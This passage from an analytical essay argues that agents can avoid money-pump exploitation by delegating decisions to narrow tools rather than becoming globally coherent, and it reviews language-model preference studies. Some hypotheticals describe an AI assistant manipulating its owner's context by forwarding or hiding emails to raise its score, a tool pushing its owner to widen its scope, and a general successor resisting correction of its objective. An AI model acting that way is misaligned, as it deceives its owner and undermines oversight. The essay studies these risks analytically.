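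A tool that took over most of an agent's life would therefore still have to treat many decisions separately. Making it consistent could also be a mistake. Camara proves that, for many objectives that don't meet the condition, a tractable method whose choices satisfy the expected-utility axioms cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result, however small. Other tractable methods can guarantee a substantial fraction, such as a half, but they violate the axioms. Some are greedy algorithms, which build up a solution one step at a time and violate continuity. Continuity is the axiom that an agent can violate without being exposed to any known money pump, so these algorithms may still be safe from exploitation. Others choose partly at random and might need a separate safeguard against paying to reverse an earlier choice.

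These results apply to long and difficult problems. In a short problem, such as six connected choices between two options, a tool can check all 64 combinations. The results also don't predict what an agent will do when a problem is too hard, because Camara (2023) addresses what people can do when they face an intractable problem, not what they will do. But the results do give a reason to expect several tools, or one tool that works in sections, rather than a single optimizer that considers every decision together.

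### Exploiters that move on

The cost-benefit test assumes that the share of exploitative offers stays the same after the agent delegates, but traders who can no longer make money from the traveller's tickets may try its hotel bookings instead.

Suppose the traveller also gets 1,000 hotel offers a year, of which five are exploitative. A hotel program would cost $600 and save $225, so the traveller buys only the ticket program. Fifteen of the 20 ticket traders then switch to hotels, which raises the number of exploitative hotel offers to 20. A hotel program would now save $900, so it would be worth buying.

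| Arrangement | Losses to traders | Cost of programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programs | $1,250 | $0 | $1,250 |
| Ticket program, traders stay put | $350 | $600 | $950 |
| Ticket program, 15 traders switch | $1,025 | $600 | $1,625 |
| Both programs | $125 | $1,200 | $1,325 |

Each purchase looks worthwhile when the traveller makes it, but the two programs together cost more than they save. Cancelling the ticket program wouldn't help, because the traders would go back to tickets. To avoid the loss, the traveller has to predict where the traders will go before it buys anything, much as Omohundro expects a system to address foreseeable exploiters as well as current ones.

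The result changes if the hotel program costs less because it can reuse the ticket program's software and its price for an hour of travel. If the hotel program costs $400, the total with both programs falls to $1,125, which is less than the traveller would lose without them. Such savings favour delegating more decisions, but each added tool that trades the same resources must use the same prices as the others.

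How many traders switch depends on the conditions Bales lists. A trader who knows about the traveller's taste for cities may know nothing about its taste in hotels, and may have no rooms to sell. A general-purpose AI system that studied the traveller's behaviour could find new weaknesses more easily, so narrow scope would protect the traveller less against such a system.

The agent may also develop new weaknesses. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the expected-utility axioms than humans do. This may be because more intelligent agents notice more distinctions and have preferences about them, which gives them more ways to be inconsistent. If so, an agent that becomes more capable may keep finding new decisions to delegate.

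### Whether consistency becomes a habit

Consistency could spread without new tools if an agent that loses money on one kind of decision becomes more careful about others. Economists have studied a related question in experiments on preference reversals, where people consider one bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

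Suppose someone prefers the safer of two bets but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $5. A trader sells them the riskier bet for $5, exchanges it for the safer one, and buys that back for $4. They have lost $1 and own neither bet, so the trader can begin again.

Preference reversals are common in laboratory experiments, but earlier studies cited in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) suggest that they become weaker when people take part in repeated markets. The same studies suggest that the gap between what people will pay for something and what they would sell it for also shrinks.

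People in such a market might have learned to distrust the trader, to price those particular bets correctly, or to check their prices against their choices in general. Only the last lesson would make them more consistent in decisions that nobody exploits. Economists call an effect like this a rationality spillover, after *Rationality Spillovers* (2001), by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren. To detect one, researchers could take money from some participants through a cycle of bets, leave a comparison group alone, and then compare the two groups on a different kind of decision without a trader.

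Overall market results can't show whether individuals have changed. Millimet reports evidence from a field experiment on market learning that aggregate outcomes quickly approach the predictions of standard economic theory. Laibson describes a model in which this happens even though many people never become rational. Some workers plan their savings, others accept whatever rate their employer sets, and the rest spend everything they can. The government taxes all of them to pay for pensions, and employers choose a sensible default rate. On average, people then consume as much in retirement as they did while working, as if everyone had planned. Laibson calls this "pseudo-rationality". The workers who accept the default have in effect delegated their decision about how much to save, and most of the consistency comes from the institutions.

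A tool could even prevent a spillover, because if the booking program stops the traveller from losing money, the traveller has less reason to notice that its preferences are cyclic. But users may also learn something from a tool. The Indian investors who tried a portfolio optimizer showed weaker biases afterwards. D'Acunto and colleagues measured those biases in stock trading, though, which is the kind of decision the optimizer covered, so the study doesn't show whether the effect spread further.

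### A tool that can change its own context

An agent with many tools might replace them with one that covers everything, so that different tools no longer trade the same things at conflicting rates. But a tool that works in several contexts may be able to influence which context it is in, and so improve its score without serving its owner any better.

Suppose a household assistant judges outcomes by one standard when its owner is working and by another when the owner is resting. Let *R*(*s*, *c*) be the score for a state of the world *s* in context *c*. The assistant maximizes the total over time:

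Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

Suppose an hour of work scores 10 and an hour of rest scores 4. The owner is about to rest for three hours, which would score 12. The assistant could instead forward an email that will send the owner back to work for those three hours, which would score 30. It forwards the email, although the owner never decided that an hour of work was worth more than an hour of rest.

The owner may have chosen the two scales separately and never meant to compare them. Multiplying every score for rest by three would not change how the assistant helps the owner to rest. But a quiet hour would then score 12, and the assistant would have a reason to hide important emails. In general, the owner can replace the scores in one context with

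*aR*(*s*, *c*) + *b*

for any positive *a* and any *b* without affecting choices made within that context. The same change can reverse the assistant's preference about which context to bring about.

A narrow tool may itself have an incentive to push delegation further than its owner intended. If a booking program's objective adds up its successes over the year, and the program can influence how many decisions reach it, it will gain by encouraging more travel. It could also gain by persuading its owner to widen the scope rule. A tool that scores each decision separately, and gets no credit for the number of decisions, doesn't have this incentive.

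One possible remedy is for the assistant to compare two plans by their total scores only if both have the same context schedule, which is a sequence of contexts such as three hours of rest. It can then find the best way to spend three hours resting, or the best way to spend them working, but it has no preference between the two. Its preferences are locally complete, meaning that they have no gaps within a schedule, but they have gaps between schedules, so no single utility function represents them. Tan and colleagues recommend tool-like systems of this general kind.

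Such an assistant is much harder to build than to describe. Even if it has no preference for work over rest, it may forward the email, because its preferences permit either choice. It needs a further rule, such as keeping to the schedule the owner would have followed without its help. To apply that rule, it has to predict what the owner would have done.

Useful help also tends to change the owner's schedule. Suppose the assistant can finish a report early, so that the owner works for one hour and rests for two instead of working for two and resting for one. Because the schedules differ, the assistant can't tell that finishing early is better. An exception for changes the owner would welcome would let it finish the report, but to apply the exception it would need to know how the owner compares work with rest, which the remedy was supposed to make unnecessary.

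Uncertainty makes the boundary harder to draw. Suppose each email the assistant forwards has a 1% chance of drawing the owner back to work. If any difference in this probability makes two plans incomparable, the assistant can rank almost no plans, since most actions have some effect on what the owner does next. If it ignores differences as small as 1%, it can forward 50 emails that together have about a 40% chance of drawing the owner back.

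Training is another obstacle. Tan and colleagues list several ways to represent incomplete preferences, including utilities made up of several numbers or a range of numbers, but they point out that common methods of learning from human feedback assume a single reward or utility function can represent what people want. A designer who trained the assistant with one reward for all contexts would put work and rest back on a common scale, and the assistant would again have a reason to forward the email.

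## What delegation does to the argument for coherence pressure

A traveller that delegates only its tickets and insurance keeps its inconsistent preferences about everything else, perhaps for good. Omohundro's argument predicts that a capable agent will instead become coherent throughout. In steps, the argument is:

1. Other parties can exploit an agent that has inconsistent preferences.
2. A capable agent will notice this and put a stop to it, or lose out to agents that don't have the problem.
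3. The way to put a stop to it is to become coherent.
4. Capable agents will therefore be coherent as a whole.

In a summary of Bales's paper, Riley Harris divides the argument differently, into three claims: AI systems will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and people can predict how a maximizer will behave. Bales rejects all three. Delegation gives a reason to reject the second, which has the same role in the argument as step 3.

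### Protection without reform

Suppose one traveller dealing with the carrier has reformed its preferences and now ranks Memphis above New York and New York above Chicago, while another still has cyclic preferences but uses a program that applies the same ranking. Both give the same answer to every ticket offer, so the carrier earns the same from each. A developer who keeps whichever traveller wastes less on tickets has no reason to favour the reformed one, and a market that drives out travellers who run out of money gives it no advantage either. If reform costs more than the program, the delegating traveller may do better.

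The argument therefore needs a weaker step 3: to stop exploitation, an agent must make its exposed decisions coherent, as well as its decisions about the tools that make them. Decisions about the tools matter because a traveller that keeps resetting its program can lose as much as one without a program. Step 4 follows from this weaker step only if nearly all of an agent's decisions are exposed.

More decisions may become exposed to exploitation as other agents become coherent. *Agency and Coherence* contrasts an environment of inanimate matter, where an incoherent agent runs into traps only by chance, with a population of coherent agents that look for its weaknesses. The essay also observes that developers usually train machine-learning models without other agents around, so the models face less of this pressure during training.

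Greater exposure to exploitation favours reform only if the separate tools together cost more than reforming everything at once. Suppose reform would cost an agent $10,000, including whatever it gives up by changing its preferences, and a tool for each class of decision costs $600. Delegation is cheaper for up to 16 classes, and reform is cheaper from the 17th. An agent that faces skilled exploiters everywhere might need that many tools, but the argument doesn't show that capable agents generally do.

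### Three conclusions people draw

Writers on AI use the argument to support at least three conclusions:

- capable agents must become globally coherent;
- capable agents tend to become more coherent, though perhaps never completely;
- coherent optimization will appear somewhere, either in the agent or in something it builds.

Delegation undermines the claim that agents *must* become globally coherent, because it offers them another way to avoid losses from exploitation. They may still become globally coherent for other reasons.

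In her answer to Shah, Grace argues that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some kinds of behaviour more likely. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities, one expanding into textiles and the next cutting everything outside the core business. A more coherent company wastes less and so pursues its goals more forcefully. She concludes that coherence pressure pushes AI systems towards goal-directed behaviour, and at least weakly towards danger, but she treats it as one incentive among others.

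Whether delegation supports the argument for coherence pressure depends on whether one measures coherence in an agent's conduct or in its preferences. Suppose an agent has a preference cycle in each of ten classes of decision and delegates two of the classes to consistent tools. Its conduct now has eight cycles, but its preferences still have ten.

Delegation also reduces an agent's incentive to make its own preferences coherent. A traveller who loses $1,000 a year to ticket traders could save that much by making their preferences among cities coherent. Once a program catches 90% of those offers, the same change would save only $100. So delegation supports the prediction that agents will behave more coherently, but gives less reason to expect their preferences to change.

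Delegation does not weaken the claim that coherent optimization will appear somewhere. The booking program is a coherent optimizer, and the traveller got it to avoid exploitation.

### Counting the agent and its tool as one

A defender of the original argument could say that the traveller and its program together form a single agent, more coherent than the traveller alone, and that coherence pressure applies to the pair. Grace's essay suggests this view in a footnote, which describes an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and whose AI system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The system may consistently value red balls differently on Tuesdays, but Grace says that it and its owner "together could have done better".

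This is a fair description of how the pair handles tickets. But the pair is coherent only about tickets, since the program adds no consistent ranking of food or friends. Armstrong's warning that a maximizer sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out does not apply to the pair, which has no utility function for most of what it does.

Another of Grace's examples raises a problem for the defender because it supports her view that motives count as well as behaviour. Two couples are sitting in cars parked in driveways. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but Grace expects the unhappy couple to settle their disagreement eventually and drive off.

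In Memphis, the traveller and its program are like the unhappy couple. The traveller wants to go to Chicago, the program refuses, and they stay where they are. Grace rejects judging coherence by behaviour alone, because almost anything would then count as one coherent agent, including this pair. By her own standard, the two are still in conflict, and this may affect what they do later if the traveller pays a technician to change the program's setting. They are coherent about tickets in her sense only if the traveller is content to leave the program alone.

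### When the tools hold most of the money

Even if an agent never reforms, its inconsistent preferences might control less and less of its wealth. Suppose tools manage a tenth of the wealth and that part grows by 5% a year, while exploitation holds the growth of the rest to 1%. The tools then manage 44% of the wealth after 50 years and 84% after 100. Something similar could happen between agents. *Agency and Coherence* describes incoherent agents as pools of resources for coherent ones to exploit, so coherent agents gain the money that incoherent ones lose.

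The calculation assumes the tools keep what they earn. If the agent spends the extra four percentage points of growth each year, the tools' share stays at a tenth, and the agent uses the extra money according to its own preferences. The tools can also hold a large share of the agent's wealth without making a large share of its decisions, just as someone whose pension fund holds most of their savings still chooses their own friends.

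The objection is stronger if the tools also decide how much to reinvest and how much the agent may spend. Coherent procedures would then control most of the agent's resources, and if they wasted nothing among themselves, they would act like parts of a single maximizer. This kind of growth could therefore bring the agent close to global coherence without any reform, but the agent would first have to let the tools set their own budgets.

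### Building a maximizer instead of becoming one

In the discussion of *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a commenter objected to DragonGod's view that intelligent systems will not converge on global coherence, saying that incoherent agents can still build separate maximizers. DragonGod replied that evolution and machine learning don't produce maximizers, that systems with changeable values don't turn themselves into maximizers, and that nobody knows how to design a competent maximizer.

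The commenter thought that people might learn how to build an optimizer with a fixed goal within a few years, or that AI systems might learn soon after people build them. The commenter argued that such an optimizer must be possible in principle because one can always put a mind inside a "plan evaluation loop", where the mind suggests plans, a fixed standard scores them, and the system carries out the highest-scoring one. The commenter called this inefficient and, for most goals, a very bad idea, but expected that someone determined enough would make it more efficient.

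Another participant suggested that building a successor is the normal route to coherence. In this view, humans are not fully coherent because evolution produced a species able to build coherent machines before it produced a coherent species. DragonGod replied that even if maximizers can exist, it does not follow that anyone will build them.

The commenter seems right that an incoherent agent can build a maximizer. The booking program is a small plan evaluation loop that scores trips and books the best one. Delegation strengthens the point, because avoiding exploitation gives an incoherent agent a reason to build such loops.

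But that reason applies only to the exposed decisions. In the traveller example, tools could save a total of $1,827 a year across the four classes of decision, and the ticket and insurance tools account for $1,700 of that. If the traveller already had those two tools, a general successor that took over every decision could save it at most another $127 a year on the four classes, and would also decide what the traveller eats and which friends it helps.

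| | Ticket program | General successor |
|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Whether to accept a ticket offer | Everything, including which other tools to keep |
| Protection it adds | Stops money pumps that use tickets | Also stops pumps that combine different goods or appear in new places |
| Effect of a mistake in its objective | Some bad trips and some missed ones | Possible loss of anything the objective leaves out |
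| Correcting the mistake | The owner changes the setting or stops using it | It may try to prevent the change, which would lower its score by its present objective |

The successor's extra protection could be worth more than $127 if exploiters keep moving to new areas. When a trader switches from tickets to hotels, the successor can protect its owner without the owner first buying a hotel program. It may also recognize lies, which consistency alone doesn't protect against. But the broad knowledge and freedom of action that make this possible also make its mistakes more dangerous. The ticket program follows its objective just as consistently and can do little harm, so most of the added danger comes from the successor's generality.

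People also have reasons to build general optimizers that have nothing to do with money pumps. A company may build one because customers will pay for a system that can handle any task. Narrow tools don't remove this motive, so someone who fears general maximizers can accept the whole argument about delegation and still be worried. But they can't use the threat of exploitation to show that agents need to build a general maximizer.

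### Whether the agent has a reason to act

Step 2 assumes that an agent that notices its losses will want to stop them. Grace questions this in *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?* A money pump leaves the agent with less money, which it considers worse, but does so through trades it considers improvements. She asks why the agent should reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

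Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can swap one apple for $2, then the $2 for two apples. Because it is indifferent about each swap, it values one apple as much as two and, by repeating the swaps, as much as any number. If it also values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. Such an agent can use the same reasoning to justify becoming either more or less coherent.

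She acknowledges that slightly incoherent people don't think of themselves as indifferent between everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time. She asks what reason they have to do so, and whether it would also apply to a very different kind of mind. In a footnote to her answer to Shah, she says it is unclear whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standard, want to reform, though she guesses that such creatures often do.

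One commenter compared the process to a market, where prices become more consistent because many people look for differences they can profit from. The comparison explains how outside pressure could spread consistency, but not why the agent itself should prefer to be consistent.

Another comment suggests limiting the problem by not trading some values for others. People often refuse to trade sacred values for secular ones, and one set can stay coherent while the other is incoherent, as long as no trade connects them. If the agent with two prices for apples never trades apples or money for friendship, the conflicting prices have no bearing on what friendship is worth to it. A scope rule can create this kind of separation, but only if nothing that passes through the tool can also buy things outside its scope.

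Nor does an incoherent agent necessarily become more coherent as it learns. Boris Babic points out that updating beliefs by Bayes' rule can make an incoherent agent either more or less coherent, depending on what it observes. Suppose a traveller gives these probabilities to a storm forecast and a flight delay:

| | Delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|
| Storm forecast | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| No storm forecast | 0.25 | 0.25 |

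The four numbers add up to 1.1, and the traveller also gives a storm forecast a probability of 0.5. Its probabilities of a delay and of no delay are initially 0.55 each, so a bookmaker could sell it a pair of tickets for a sure profit of 10 cents. If it hears a storm forecast, it divides 0.30 by 0.5 and raises each probability to 0.6, which doubles the bookmaker's profit to 20 cents. If it hears that no storm is coming, each probability falls to 0.5 and the profit disappears. The traveller follows the same rule in both cases, so whether it becomes more coherent depends only on which forecast it happens to hear.

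Grace's question applies to delegation too, since buying a program is also a choice. If the traveller has no more reason to keep its $60 than to lose it on another lap, it has no more reason to buy a program that refuses the trip to Chicago than one that accepts every trip. To have a reason to choose the program that refuses, the traveller must give more weight to the comparison between Memphis with $600 and Memphis with $540 than to the three attractive trades that lead from the first to the second.

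Delegation requires less than reform does, however, because the traveller doesn't have to decide that its preference for Chicago was a mistake. Even if the traveller has no reason of its own to buy the program, an employer or developer who dislikes the losses can install one.

### Do larger language models have more coherent preferences?

Researchers have begun to measure coherence in language models, which offers some evidence about whether capable systems become more coherent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes taken from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question several times and in both orders, then fitted a utility function to the answers. In their method, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*),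 and a model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger, and the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. These results support Grace's prediction about tendencies more than they support global coherence.

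Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenge the assumption that a model's remaining inconsistencies are random noise around one ranking. If they were, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time, would choose A over C at least 70% of the time. They tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case, they found more violations of this rule than noise could explain, even after allowing for the wording and order of the questions. In one set of dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

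A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of almost five, although the method becomes less reliable at that number. On jokes, Gemma 4 had about three. The researchers claim only that models behave as if they contained several rankings, not that the rankings exist as separate parts.

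The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a model can violate the condition that Chawla and colleagues test without having cyclic preferences. In the example above, a model that chooses A over C only 55% of the time violates the condition, but it still prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. The studies also used different models and questions.

### Why these measures don't show exploitability

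A model with no cycles in its preferences can still lose money. Suppose it chooses A over B 90% of the time, decides each offer separately, and ignores fees as small as $1. A utility function with noise fits these choices perfectly. But a trader can keep offering the model B in exchange for A and $1 until it accepts, which takes ten offers on average. The trader can then sell A back for B and another $1, earning $2 about every 11 offers.

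Conversely, a preference cycle may be harmless. No trader can sell a model the legal right of AI systems to own property, so no trader can exploit an inconsistent preference about it. Mazeika and colleagues also mostly measured stated preferences. Since the models' open-ended answers often didn't match their fitted utilities, consistent stated preferences don't guarantee consistent trades.

Another of their results suggests a weakness in how models choose between payments at different times. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. Larger models fitted hyperbolic discounting more closely, in which the value of a sum falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose a model divides a sum by 1 + 0.1*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. It prefers $1,150 in 14 months (valued at about $479) to $1,000 in 12 months (about $455). A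 year later, it prefers the $1,000, which is now due immediately, to the $1,150 due in two months, which it values at about $958. A trader could charge it a small fee to swap the $1,000 payment for the $1,150 one, and a second fee a year later to swap back. The researchers did not test for this reversal, which requires the model to apply the same curve again at the later date.

Coherence about money also doesn't protect a model from being influenced by how an offer looks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) derives utilities from the scores that models give to the possible answers in a menu. The models responded to the economic content like textbook rational agents, but features with no economic meaning also affected their choices. If the label on an option were one such feature, a trader could choose labels that favoured its own offers. The models' attitudes to risk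 also differed enough to produce different investment portfolios. The paper warns that an owner who lets a model allocate money also gives authority to the model's preferences. A language model used as a tool therefore has its own objective unless its owner supplies one.

### The "Hot Mess" results

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something different. They asked whether a model's mistakes are the same each time or vary from one attempt to the next. They divide its error into squared bias, which comes from consistent mistakes, and variance, which comes from inconsistent ones. Their measure of incoherence is

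variance / (bias² + variance)

They usually ran each task at least 30 times, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This was true even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy.

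Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that their incoherence measure captures only the share of error that comes from variance, not how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores more than 99.9% for incoherence, although it makes almost no errors and could pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer scores zero. RobertM also notes that in another model family, Gemma 3, incoherence fell as models got larger on four of five groups of questions.

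One of the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. A longer reply in the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* defended the measure as a way to predict what a capable system's remaining failures will look like. It added that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. But one was a survey in which people ranked AI systems, animals, humans and organizations, and the other used transformers trained to imitate a simple optimizer. Neither provides much evidence about how general-purpose language models change with size.

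*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* attributes the finding about longer reasoning to the questions rather than the models, arguing that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

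The measure may help predict accidents, but it has little connection with money pumps. The original traveller loses $60 on every lap, but it makes the same choices each time, so a score based on variance would not detect the problem. A model that gave a different wrong answer to a history question each time would score very high, though nobody could profit from its inconsistency.

The experiments do suggest a practical advantage for narrow tools. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. They note that this is impractical for a system acting in the world, which usually can't undo its actions. But a tool that judges one offer at a time can judge each offer several times before accepting it. If the model that chooses A over B 90% of the time took a majority vote of nine independent answers, it would choose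 B only about once in 1,100 offers. The trader would then need about 100 times as many offers to make the same $2. Writing the ranking down once and following it would stop the trader completely.

A commenter on RobertM's post argues that because an agent's capacity for planning and self-improvement is limited, it may achieve more by using that capacity on its projects than on making itself coherent. It could even overpower a more coherent but less intelligent rival. The commenter also argues that an agent with unbounded goals has more reason to work on coherence early, since it has more to gain. If this is right, the pressure towards global coherence depends partly on what an agent wants, and is weakest for agents with modest goals and access to tools that take few resources to use.

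Researchers could measure exploitability directly by giving a model some goods and money, letting a trader make it a long series of offers, and recording how much money it loses through trades that return it to the same goods. Paleka and colleagues calculate a similar measure, guaranteed profit, but it covers only beliefs. Researchers could run the test on models of different sizes, with and without a narrow tool that enforces a fixed ranking, to see whether larger models lose less by themselves and how much of the remaining loss the tool prevents.
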